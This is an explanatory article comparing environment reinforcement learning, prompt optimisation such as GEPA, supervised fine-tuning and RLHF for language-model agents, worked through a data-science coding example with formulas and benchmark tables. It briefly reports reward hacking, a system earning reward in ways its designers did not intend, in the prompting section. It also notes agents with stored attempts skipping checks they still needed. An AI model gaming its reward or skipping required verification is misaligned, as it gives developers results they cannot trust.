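# Reinforcement learning for language-model agents, compared with prompting, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF

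## Language models acting over many turns, and four ways to improve them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Early models answered one prompt with one response. A language-model agent writes an action as text, a program outside the model carries it out, and the model reads the result, also as text, before writing its next action. The environment where the actions take effect may be a website, a code interpreter or a simulated household. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides such an agent into the model and a harness, which is the ordinary code that builds prompts, calls tools and passes results back.

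Developers have four main ways to make an agent better at its task. They can improve the prompt. They can train the model to reproduce good examples, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They can train it with a reward fitted to human preferences, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Or they can let the agent act, score what happens, and adjust the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, which is called environment reinforcement learning (environment RL).

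### One attempt at a data-science task

Wen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement*, built an environment in which an agent writes and debugs data-science code. Their agent was CodeLlama-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model specialised for programming. Each task supplies a table of data and asks for a Python function that trains a classifier on it with the machine-learning library scikit-learn. One table, on pharyngitis (inflammation of the throat), has 512 records in two classes. Half of the records are for training the classifier and half for checking it.

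The environment scores working code by its classifier's ROC AUC, a number between 0 and 1. With two classes, this is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

An attempt at the pharyngitis task begins with an observation that contains a line naming the dataset, the opening of a function named `build_model`, and an instruction to return a trained scikit-learn model. In its first action, the agent fills in the function. Its code imports a support vector classifier, a standard method that separates two classes with a boundary. It then sets two of the classifier's options, fits it to the training data and returns it. The code is sensible, but it fails, and the environment returns an error that `predict_proba` is not available. Computing the ROC AUC requires an estimated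 probability for each case, which this classifier does not provide unless the programmer enables that option. The agent receives a reward of −1.

The second observation repeats the task description and adds the failed code, the error message and a request to fix the error. The agent's second action is the same code with one extra argument, `probability=True`. The code now runs, the environment returns the ROC AUC as the reward, and the attempt ends. The calculations below assume a score of 0.70. If the agent had kept writing broken code, the environment would have stopped it after five actions, the limit set by the interaction budget.

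Each of the two programs is one action, however many tokens it contains. A turn is an action together with the observation that follows it. A trajectory, or rollout, is the whole record from the first observation to the last action.

### The attempt as a decision process

Reinforcement learning describes such an attempt as a Markov decision process. At step $t$ the process is in a state $s_t$. The agent chooses an action $a_t$, the environment pays a reward $r_t$ and moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the rule for that move is the transition function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so anything from the past that still matters has to be part of the state. For the data-science agent, states and actions are both pieces of text, and the reward function of Wen and colleagues is

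$$r(s_t, a_t) = \begin{cases} \text{ROC AUC} & \text{if the code runs} \\ -1 & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

The agent's goal is a high return, the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the attempt above has a return of $-1 + 0.99 \times 0.70 = -0.307$. An agent that wrote the corrected code straight away would get 0.70, and one that failed five times would get about −4.90. The return is therefore higher for better classifiers and lower for each crash that comes before them.

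A designer could have chosen differently. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, describe agents that repair bugs in large software projects, and there the only reward comes at the end: 1 if the final repair passes all the tests and 0 if it does not. Under that rule a clumsy success and a clean one are worth the same. The discount factor is also a matter of choice. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set it to 1, on the ground that text generation always comes to an end and the sum cannot grow without limit. (Whether to discount between the tokens inside one action is a separate question, which belongs to credit assignment.)

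What the state contains matters as well. Huang and colleagues define it as the prompt plus everything that has happened since, so that each new state is the old one with the latest action and observation added at the end:

$$s_{t+1} = s_t \circ a_t \circ o_t$$

where $\circ$ means joining two texts and $o_t$ is the observation. In the data-science environment the next prompt holds only the task, the most recent code and its error. By the third action, the agent's first mistake has dropped out of its context, and nothing there would stop it from making that mistake again.

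In most environments the agent also sees only part of the state of the world. The pharyngitis agent, for example, never sees the correct answers for the held-out records. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) therefore models agent training as a partially observable decision process with many steps and a sum of discounted rewards. It contrasts this with preference-based training, where the process has a single step consisting of one prompt, one response and one score. *Agent-R1* (2025), a software framework for training agents, uses the same distinction and treats each round of interaction as one transition.

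### Why there are so many possible actions

The agent's policy, written $\pi_\theta$, is the probability distribution from which it draws what to write, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The model only ever produces probabilities for the next token. The probability of a whole action comes from the chain rule of probability, which multiplies them together:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(w^j \mid s, w^1, \dots, w^{j-1})$$

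Here $w^1, \dots, w^n$ are the tokens of the action, and each factor depends on the state and the tokens already written. If an action has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.99, the whole action has a probability of about 0.37. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, $\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \sum_j \log \pi_\theta(w^j \mid \dots)$, which is easier to compute with and lets training work on each token separately.

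The same structure makes the space of actions enormous. With a vocabulary of three tokens, there are $3 \times 3 = 9$ texts of length two, and each further position multiplies the count by three. A vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V^l$ texts of length $l$. Wen and colleagues used a vocabulary of 32,016 tokens and a length of 256, which gives about $10^{1153}$ possible actions. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and an agent can try only a tiny fraction. Environment RL can work only because the pretrained model already puts most of its probability on text that looks like a reasonable program.

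The two actions in the example differ by a few tokens. After writing `kernel='rbf'`, the model can either close the bracket or write a comma and then `probability=True`. If training shifts probability from the bracket to the comma at that position, the agent will more often get the task right on the first try.

Some writers, including Shen and colleagues, describe the decision process at the level of tokens. Each token is an action, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and a transition adds the new token to the end. This fits a single response exactly, but an agent's trajectory has steps from turn to turn as well as from token to token, because the environment responds each time the model finishes a turn. Below, "action" always means the whole text that the environment executes.

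### The policy gradient

Training looks for weights that make the expected return as high as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}[G(\tau)] = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, G(\tau)$$

where $\tau$ is a trajectory and $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability that the agent and its environment produce it. Gradient ascent needs the derivative of $J$ with respect to the weights. Summing over all trajectories is hopeless, but the identity $\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p$ turns the derivative into an average over trajectories that the agent actually samples:

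$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}[G(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)]$$

The probability of a trajectory is a product of the agent's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Its logarithm is a sum, and the environment's terms do not contain $\theta$, so their derivatives are zero. Shen and colleagues derive this step by step. It is therefore enough to run the environment, such as a Python interpreter or a website, and record the rewards, without differentiating through it or knowing how it works inside.

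What remains is the policy gradient. In the form that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give as the most common one, it reads

$$\hat{g} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\hat{A}_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The hats mark estimates from a finite batch of data. For each action the agent took, the formula takes the change in the weights that would make the action more likely and multiplies it by $\hat{A}_t$, a number that measures how good the action turned out to be. A positive $\hat{A}_t$ raises the action's probability and a negative one lowers it.

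### Advantage and critic

The simplest choice for that number is the return of the whole trajectory. This is the REINFORCE method (1992), which gives the right gradient on average but a very noisy one. An easy way to remove some of the noise is to count only rewards from step $t$ onwards towards $a_t$, since the second action in the example could not have caused the −1 that came before it.

The other improvement is to ask whether an action did better than expected. A score of 0.70 is excellent if the agent usually crashes at this point and poor if it usually gets 0.80. The advantage makes this comparison:

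$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$$

$V(s_t)$ is the average return from state $s_t$ onwards under the current policy, and $Q(s_t, a_t)$ is that average when the first action is $a_t$. Subtracting $V(s_t)$ leaves the expected gradient unchanged because $V(s_t)$ is the same for every action. The action probabilities always add up to one, so their gradients add up to zero, and multiplying them all by the same number still gives zero.

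Nobody knows $V$ exactly. A critic, which is a second model or an extra output layer on the first, learns to predict it. Suppose that the critic predicts a future return of 0.20 at the start of the pharyngitis task and 0.30 after the first error message, and set $\gamma = 1$ to keep the sums short. The second action earned 0.70 where the critic expected 0.30, so its advantage is +0.40. For the first action, one can add the immediate reward to the critic's prediction for the next state and subtract its prediction for the current one:

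$$\delta_0 = r_0 + \gamma V(s_1) - V(s_0) = -1 + 0.30 - 0.20 = -0.90$$

Or one can wait for the real outcome and compute $(-1 + 0.70) - 0.20 = -0.50$. The one-step estimate is less noisy but is biased by the critic's mistakes, while the full-outcome estimate avoids this bias but varies more between attempts. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) blends the two by adding up the one-step errors $\delta_t, \delta_{t+1}, \dots$ with weights that shrink by a factor $\gamma\lambda$ at each step. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives −0.90 here, $\lambda = 1$ gives −0.50, and values in between give a mixture.

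### Entropy and KL divergence

Two further quantities describe the policy itself. Policy entropy measures how spread out the next-token distribution is:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_w \pi(w) \log \pi(w)$$

If the model assigns probabilities of 0.5 each to a bracket and a comma, the entropy is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). At 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.33, and at 0.99 and 0.01 it is 0.06. An agent with very low entropy writes almost the same thing at every attempt, so it rarely finds anything better.

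The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. In this setting the second distribution usually belongs to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before RL:

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_w \pi(w) \log \frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. If the reference model gave the bracket and the comma a probability of 0.5 each, and training has moved these to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.37. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51, so the order matters. Many methods subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward or the training objective to keep the agent close to its starting point.

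### PPO: limiting each update

Running an agent is slow, and trainers want to take several gradient steps on each batch of attempts. After the first step, however, the weights have changed and the data come from a slightly outdated policy. Schulman and colleagues designed proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this situation. It tracks the ratio between the new and old probabilities of what the agent wrote,

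$$\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \,/\, \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that produced the batch, and maximises a clipped objective:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

The clip function limits the ratio to between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. For language models, trainers usually compute the ratio for each token. If a token has an old probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage, training pushes its probability up until it reaches 0.12. Beyond that, the token's term in the objective is flat and doesn't push the probability any higher on this batch. If the advantage is negative, the downward push stops at 0.08.

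Because the formula takes the minimum, clipping removes the slope only when the ratio has moved too far in the direction the advantage favors. Suppose the advantage is +1 but the ratio has fallen to 0.5, which is a move in the wrong direction. The clipped term is 0.8 and the unclipped term is 0.5, so the minimum is the unclipped term. That term still has a slope, so training can correct the error. Clipping is not a hard limit, because updates driven by other tokens can still push a probability past the boundary.

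The full PPO objective also includes a squared error that trains the critic and an optional entropy bonus. Shen and colleagues note that for language models the critic has to match the policy in capacity, which roughly doubles memory and computation, and that it becomes unstable when rewards are sparse.

### GRPO: comparing attempts with each other

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, does away with the critic. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the group's average serves as the expectation:

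$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

$R_i$ is the total reward of attempt $i$, $G$ is now the number of attempts in the group, and std is the standard deviation. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. The ratio and clipping are the same as in PPO, but the KL penalty is part of the objective instead of the reward. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments used 64 attempts per question.

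Suppose someone trained the data-science agent this way with groups of four attempts. Two attempts succeed without crashing and earn 0.70 each. The third is the attempt described above, which crashes once before succeeding and earns −0.30 without discounting. The fourth crashes twice before succeeding and earns −1.30. The mean is −0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.83, so the advantages are +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. Because the third attempt is below average, GRPO lowers the probability of all its tokens, including `probability=True`, which fixed the bug. PPO with the critic from the earlier example would have given the repair a positive advantage.

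If the reward recorded only whether the agent eventually succeeded, all four attempts would earn 1, so each attempt's numerator and the group's standard deviation would be zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) does, but only the KL penalty would then contribute to the update from this group.

Training an agent requires one more adjustment under either method. A trajectory contains both the agent's own text and text from the environment, such as the error message. The policy gradient has no term for the environment's tokens because the agent did not choose them, so trainers mask them out of both the ratio and the KL penalty. The agent still reads them as context.

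### Four methods compared

Prompting is the only one of the four methods that doesn't change the model's weights. A developer could add a line to the prompt telling the data-science agent to make sure its classifier outputs probabilities. A harness that returns error messages, as in the example, also counts as prompting if no training follows. Van Duijn and colleagues describe prompting styles that range from a plain instruction through worked examples to self-reflection, where a harness rewrites the prompt during the task. Only the last style in their classification, reinforcement fine-tuning, changes the model.

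*DeepSeekMath* writes SFT, RLHF and environment RL as one gradient, which raises or lowers the log-probability of each token according to a coefficient. In SFT the coefficient is always 1 and the text comes from a dataset of examples, such as working scripts by experienced data scientists. The model learns to copy everything in the examples, and no negative coefficient pushes it away from a mistake. In RLHF and environment RL the model writes the text itself, and the coefficient depends on a reward. In RLHF the reward comes from a model of human judgement, which might have been trained on people's choices between pairs of scripts. In environment RL the reward comes from running the script.

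| Method | What changes | Where the signal comes from | Whose behaviour generates the data | What developers must supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The context | Instructions, examples and any feedback during the attempt | Nobody's, since there is no training; the agent's own earlier actions may enter its context | A prompt and a harness |
| SFT | The weights | The tokens of the examples | Usually people or another model; sometimes the same model, after someone has filtered its attempts | Demonstrations of good behaviour |
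| RLHF | The weights | A reward model fitted to human preferences | The model in training, whose responses the reward model scores | Human comparisons, a reward model and a set of prompts |
| Environment RL | The weights | Rewards that follow from the agent's actions | The agent in training | Tasks, an environment that can run many attempts, and a reward function |

Developers often use several of these methods on the same model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes RLHF as starting from a model that can already follow instructions. He lists SFT, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (rewards that a program can check) as the three kinds of training that now follow pretraining. A data-science agent may have been through SFT and preference fine-tuning before it attempts the pharyngitis task, and it will still need a prompt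 when environment RL begins.

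## Improving an agent by prompting alone

The simplest thing to add to a prompt is a worked example. For the data-science agent, this could be a finished task from another table, with code that sets `probability=True`. The model would probably copy the pattern.

ReAct (2023) prompts the model to write a short piece of reasoning before each action. For example, the data-science agent might note that its classifier must output probabilities before it fills in the function. The reasoning has no effect on the environment, but the model's next tokens depend on it, so it makes the correct code more likely.

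In Reflexion (2023), the model reads the record of a failed attempt and writes a criticism of it, which the harness puts into the prompt for the next attempt. If the agent had crashed five times on the pharyngitis task, the model might write a reminder to enable probability estimates before fitting the classifier. Such an agent can stop improving, as an untrained reflection baseline did in experiments by Wen and colleagues.

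Notes can also carry over from one task to another. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) groups Reflexion with later systems, such as ReasoningBank and ACE, that turn past attempts into revised instructions or compact notes. Its main criticism is that these systems lack explicit credit assignment. The model judges in words which step caused a failure, and that judgment may be wrong.

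### How much past attempts help

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour et al., 2026) compared stored attempts with weight updates on the same tasks. The agent, an open nine-billion-parameter model called Qwen3.5-9B, worked through streams of 21 to 44 related tasks in four environments, making 16 attempts at a time. The score counted only attempts made before the agent had learned anything from the current task, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks.

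The best memory rule kept the full text of at most one successful attempt per task and stopped adding attempts when space ran out. The table gives success rates (%) for that rule, for GRPO, and for the two combined.

| Environment | No adaptation | GRPO | Stored attempts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs in one code repository | 13.4 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| File tasks in simulated apps | 57.7 | 61.3 | 78.2 | 74.5 |
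| Measurements in a simulated laboratory | 15.6 | 31.8 | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| Faulty queries to one database | 28.5 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Mean | 28.8 | 37.0 | 49.4 | 51.6 |

Agents with stored attempts spent fewer turns examining code, documentation and their surroundings, but they also skipped checks they still needed. On the database tasks, they increasingly submitted an answer without running a query first, and on the last task of one stream all 16 attempts did this. Adding GRPO brought the checking back towards its original level.

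The setting suits memory well because tasks that share a repository or a database also share facts, and an agent can use a fact from its context on the next attempt. GRPO had a few dozen tasks to learn from, which is very little for RL, so the result does not show what a long training run would achieve.

Stored attempts may work mainly as examples to copy. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) tested this by keeping the same five trajectories in the prompt and varying only whether the rewards recorded beside them were true, random or reversed. It concludes that the effect of stored attempts is closer to imitation than to RL. Memory can also reduce an agent's performance. In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), a second model decided when to remind a working agent of earlier events. A model not trained for this role lowered the average reward on a set of command-line tasks from 0.709 to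 0.693. After SFT and RL, the second model raised the agent's success on a separate benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 37.6% to 41.1%.

### How GEPA searches for a better prompt

A program can also search for better instructions automatically. *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) gives a general formula for such searches:

$$p_{t+1} = \Pi\left[\,p_t \oplus \rho(p_t, \phi_t)\,\right]$$

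Here $p_t$ is the current prompt and $\phi_t$ is feedback from running the agent with it. The function $\rho$ generates an edit, $\oplus$ applies it, and $\Pi$ determines whether the result is kept. The aim is a high expected reward, as in RL.

The best-known method of this kind is GEPA (Genetic-Pareto; Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025). It needs a feedback set of tasks to learn from and a selection set for comparing prompts.

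1. GEPA scores the starting prompt on the selection set and puts it into a pool of candidates.
2. It picks a candidate and runs it on three tasks from the feedback set. It records the model's reasoning, the tool calls and their results, the score, and any text that the evaluator produced, such as a compiler error.
3. A language model reads this record together with the current prompt, works out what went wrong, and writes a new version. If the system has several prompts, GEPA revises one at a time, in rotation.
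4. GEPA runs the new version on the same three tasks. If the score rises, the new version joins the pool and GEPA scores it on the whole selection set. Otherwise GEPA discards it.
5. When the budget of rollouts runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the selection set.

The third step reduces the number of attempts the method needs. When code for the pharyngitis task crashes, GRPO receives only the reward of −1 and needs many attempts to find the cause. The error message contains `predict_proba`, and a model that reads it can write the correct rule after one failure.

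The choice in the second step uses a Pareto set, which means a set of candidates that no other candidate beats across the board. Suppose the pool holds three prompts with these scores on three selection tasks:

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

GEPA first finds the best prompt for each task: A for task 1, B for task 2, and A and C tied for task 3. It then drops C, because A is at least as good on every task and better on two. It picks one of the remaining prompts at random, weighted by the number of tasks on which each is best, so A has a probability of 2/3 and B of 1/3. A greedy search would always revise A, so it would never build on what B does well on task 2.

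Agrawal and colleagues measured an average gain of 12.4 points with Pareto selection and 6.1 with greedy selection on four tasks with Qwen3 8B. The advantage of Pareto selection may not be general. *GEPA-Curator* (2026), which optimises prompts for household, customer-service and web tasks, found little difference between the two and uses the greedy version.

The resulting prompts can be long and specific. One system answers questions by searching Wikipedia in several rounds. Its starting prompt for the second search was one line asking for a query, which GEPA expanded into a page of advice on finding documents the first search had missed. For example, if the first search returned the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the model was to search for the region.

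### The comparison with GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks, using Qwen3 8B for both. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on each task. The scores below are percentages on test questions.

| Task | What the system does | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Searches in several rounds, then answers | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | Answers, then rewrites to meet constraints | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
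| HoVer | Searches in up to three rounds for evidence | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | Removes private details, consults an outside model, rewrites its reply | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | Solves a competition problem in one step | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | Solves a maths problem in one step | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| Average | | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

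GEPA's average is 5.9 percentage points higher than GRPO's. The abstract of the 2025 paper gives the largest advantage as 20%, while the conference version of *GEPA* (Agrawal et al., 2026) gives 19 points, which matches the HotpotQA row. The claim of up to 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts and beat GRPO by 2.7 points. Over whole runs, GEPA used about a sixth as many rollouts as GRPO on average.

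The GRPO runs were modest. On most tasks they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, and the training sets held only 45 to 150 problems. Agrawal and colleagues tried several values by hand for the learning rate, the KL coefficient and gradient clipping, and they found a similar gap with full-parameter training on a two-round version of HoVer. But they note that other RL projects use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. GRPO gained one point on HotpotQA after 24,000 rollouts, which suggests that it was far from its best there.

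GEPA also received more information than GRPO. On HotpotQA and HoVer, the two tasks with the largest gaps, GEPA's feedback listed the relevant documents that the system had failed to find, while GRPO received only a score. Using such text is a strength of prompt search, but part of the advantage comes from the feedback and would shrink in environments that return only success or failure.

GRPO's one clear win, on AIME-2025, is weaker evidence than it appears. The benchmark has only 30 questions, each run five times, so a six-point gap amounts to an average of fewer than two questions per run.

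None of the six systems is an agent in the sense used here. Two answer in a single step. The others call the model several times, but ordinary code fixes the order of the calls, so the model's output never determines whether the system searches again, tries another tool or stops. The comparison with GRPO covers only one model, which has eight billion parameters. GEPA raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a commercial model, by 12.2 points, but there was no RL run on that model for comparison.

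### Later tests

With a larger training budget, RL outperformed GEPA, reversing the earlier result. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) again used Qwen3-8B, and its team included *GEPA*'s first author. On CodeIO, where the model predicts a program's output, GEPA raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.2%, and RL raised it to 41.4%. On a hard version of HoVer, the score rose from 2.6% to 10.1% with GEPA and to 19.7% with RL. RL reached its CodeIO score after 1,100 steps of 256 rollouts, or about 282,000 rollouts in all, nearly twelve times as many as GRPO had in the earlier comparison.

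In the same study, starting RL from a GEPA prompt gave 41.5% and 19.3%, almost the same as RL alone, so the model's weights eventually learned what the prompt had supplied. Alternating between prompt optimization and RL throughout training raised the scores to 43.7% and 22.9%. Prompts were most useful at the start of training. On an artificial path-finding task where the base model almost never succeeded, RL alone received almost no reward for about 250 steps, while alternating training began to receive reward at about step 50.

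*RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) used RL to train a nine-billion-parameter model to write prompts for another model, gpt-oss-20b. The prompt writer reads ten attempts by gpt-oss-20b and produces one prompt for the whole task. Its reward is gpt-oss-20b's accuracy with that prompt on the same ten questions. Training took 12,800 rollouts, and each usable prompt was tested on ten questions, so gpt-oss-20b wrote up to about 128,000 answers if it answered each question once.

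The trained writer beat GEPA on Enigmata, a set of puzzles, and on the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Extra Hard, even though GEPA used a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to revise its prompts. On the planning benchmark PlanBench, GEPA scored 50.8% and the trained writer 46.6%. On JustLogic, a logic benchmark that none of the writers had trained on, GEPA scored 65.5% and the three trained writers scored 53.0% to 54.4%. On these four single-turn benchmarks, the skill learned through RL was therefore strong on some of the training tasks but transferred only partly.

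GEPA has had mixed results on agents. *MAS-PromptBench* (Bai and Shi, 2026) tested it on nine tasks in reasoning, coding and tool use. For a single agent the average gain was 4.2 points, with a gain of 14 on one coding benchmark and a loss of 3.3 on SWE-bench Verified, where the agent repairs real software. (The percentages fit a test of 30 repairs, which would make the loss a single repair.) Results for teams of agents were less predictable, ranging from a gain of 24 points to a loss of 16. On two of the tasks, the average change fell from a gain of 2.4 points with two agents to a loss of 2.1 with ten, perhaps because a better prompt for one agent does not always help the next one in line.

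*Simplicity is Enough* (2026) tested GEPA on five business agents. Its prompts raised the score on insurance-style claim histories by 33 points but lowered it on product questions by 10.4. On customer-support triage, every change to the prompt disrupted the agent's tool calls, and GEPA reverted to the original prompt. Prompt search can also overfit to the training tasks. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA's prompt for command-line tasks grew from 5 lines to 195 and named particular training tasks, with exact file paths and error messages.

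Evidence that RL beats an optimised prompt is weaker on multi-turn tasks. *PhGPO* (2026) reports that trained agents did far better than prompting and planning baselines on three benchmarks of long tool-use tasks. Those baselines are easier to beat than a prompt found by automatic search, which is the proper comparison for a claim about RL. On the database tasks of Mirtaheri and colleagues, GRPO scored 0.4 points higher than the best memory rule, well within the margin of error. None of these studies compares a GEPA prompt with a large RL run on an agent that chooses its own actions over many turns.

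### What each method costs

Training is expensive once, while a longer prompt adds a little to every later call. The number of attempts at which the two cost the same is

$$N^* = \frac{C_{\text{train}} - C_{\text{search}}}{k \, \Delta L}$$

where $C_{\text{train}}$ and $C_{\text{search}}$ are the initial costs, $k$ is the number of model calls per attempt, and $\Delta L$ is the number of extra prompt tokens in each call. All costs here are in tokens, counting one token as one pass through the model.

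If each rollout uses 5,000 tokens, GEPA's average of 3,936 rollouts uses about 20 million tokens, and GRPO's 24,000 use 120 million. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as processing it once, so generating a token and training on it takes about four times as much as generating it alone. GRPO's total computation is therefore equivalent to generating about 480 million tokens.

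For the length of the prompt, *Reinforced Agent* (2026) offers a real case. GEPA turned a handwritten prompt of 358 tokens, for a model that reviews tool calls, into one of 1,599, and scores rose by 1.5 and 2.8 points on two measures. That is 1,241 extra tokens. If an agent makes ten calls per attempt, the extra cost is 12,410 tokens, and

$$N^* = \frac{480{,}000{,}000 - 20{,}000{,}000}{12{,}410} \approx 37{,}000 \text{ attempts.}$$

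Serving software can store its processing of an unchanging prompt and reuse it. If that cut the cost of the extra tokens to a tenth, the break-even point would rise to about 370,000 attempts. Stored trajectories lower it: with 20,000 tokens of past attempts in each of ten calls and no search cost, GRPO becomes cheaper after about 2,400 attempts.

The calculation assumes equal performance and a single training run, and every further run to tune the settings adds 480 million tokens. It also ignores changes in the length of the model's output. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised accuracy on a set of maths problems from 85.2% to 90.8% and cut the average output from 1,104 tokens to 727, mostly by telling the model to give only the final answer. Savings like these can offset the tokens that a longer prompt adds to the input.

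### When prompting is the better choice

Prompting has the clearest advantage when rollouts are scarce, for example because each one needs a slow simulation or a paid service. GEPA matched GRPO's best validation scores after 243 to 1,179 rollouts, depending on the task. A developer who can run only a thousand rollouts has little reason to begin with RL.

Prompting may also be the only choice, because many commercial models are available only through an interface that does not allow training on the developer's own reward. GEPA works in that situation, and its prompts can transfer between models. Prompts it wrote for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9 points without any changes. A person can also read a prompt before using it. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) argues that this exposes reward hacking, where a system earns reward in ways its designers did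 not intend.

Prompting also suits agents whose tasks change often. A developer can replace a note in seconds, but a model's weights keep the effects of earlier training. When Tiwari and colleagues trained a model with RL on mathematics and then on the hard version of HoVer, its accuracy on the second task fell to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there.

Finally, the base model has to be good enough to use the advice. A prompt can tell a model that programs well about `probability=True`, but it cannot supply an ability that the model lacks. In the mathematics experiment of Tiwari and colleagues, the starting model was poor at following instructions. Alternating training raised its accuracy from 20.0% to 47.2%, and almost all of that gain came from changes to the weights.

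## Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, alone and before reinforcement learning

When prompting cannot give a model an ability, a developer can train the model on trajectories, which are records of agents that have the ability. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on trajectories works like SFT on ordinary text, except that the agent wrote only part of each trajectory.

### Where demonstrations come from

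People can record demonstrations, but repairing a software bug may take 50 turns, and few people write out their reasoning and a command in a fixed format at every turn. Most recent projects have a stronger model do the tasks instead. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) uses about 430,000 trajectories of software engineering, terminal use, search and other work as SFT data, most of them generated by the model GLM-5.2.

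In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to fix bugs in Python projects, counting a fix as successful if it passed the project's tests. Two teacher models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, tried to fix each bug between 3 and 12 times. Song and colleagues discarded failed attempts, attempts longer than 100 turns or 80,000 tokens, and attempts with malformed commands. They also dropped bugs that the teachers always fixed or never fixed. In the three collections of bugs used for SFT, these filters cut the number of successful attempts from 34,944 to 12,567.

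A model can also be fine-tuned on its own successful attempts. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model attempts each task many times, a program discards the failures, and SFT continues on the rest. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that its SFT data came from large-scale rejection sampling, with a different reward signal for each domain.

This method is close to RL. If $R$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the policy gradient is

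$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}[R \, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)] = \Pr(R=1)\; \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) \mid R=1]$$

so a first SFT step on all the fresh successes points in the same direction as a REINFORCE step. After that the two methods separate, because SFT keeps training on the same stored attempts while the model changes. Rejection sampling also has nothing to learn from when every attempt at a task fails, which is where a teacher's demonstrations are most useful.

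### Training only on what the agent wrote

SFT usually masks out the environment's text, as RL does. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, write this as a special case of a more general loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i}) + \lambda \sum_{i \in \mathcal{O}} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{|\mathcal{A}| + \lambda |\mathcal{O}|}$$

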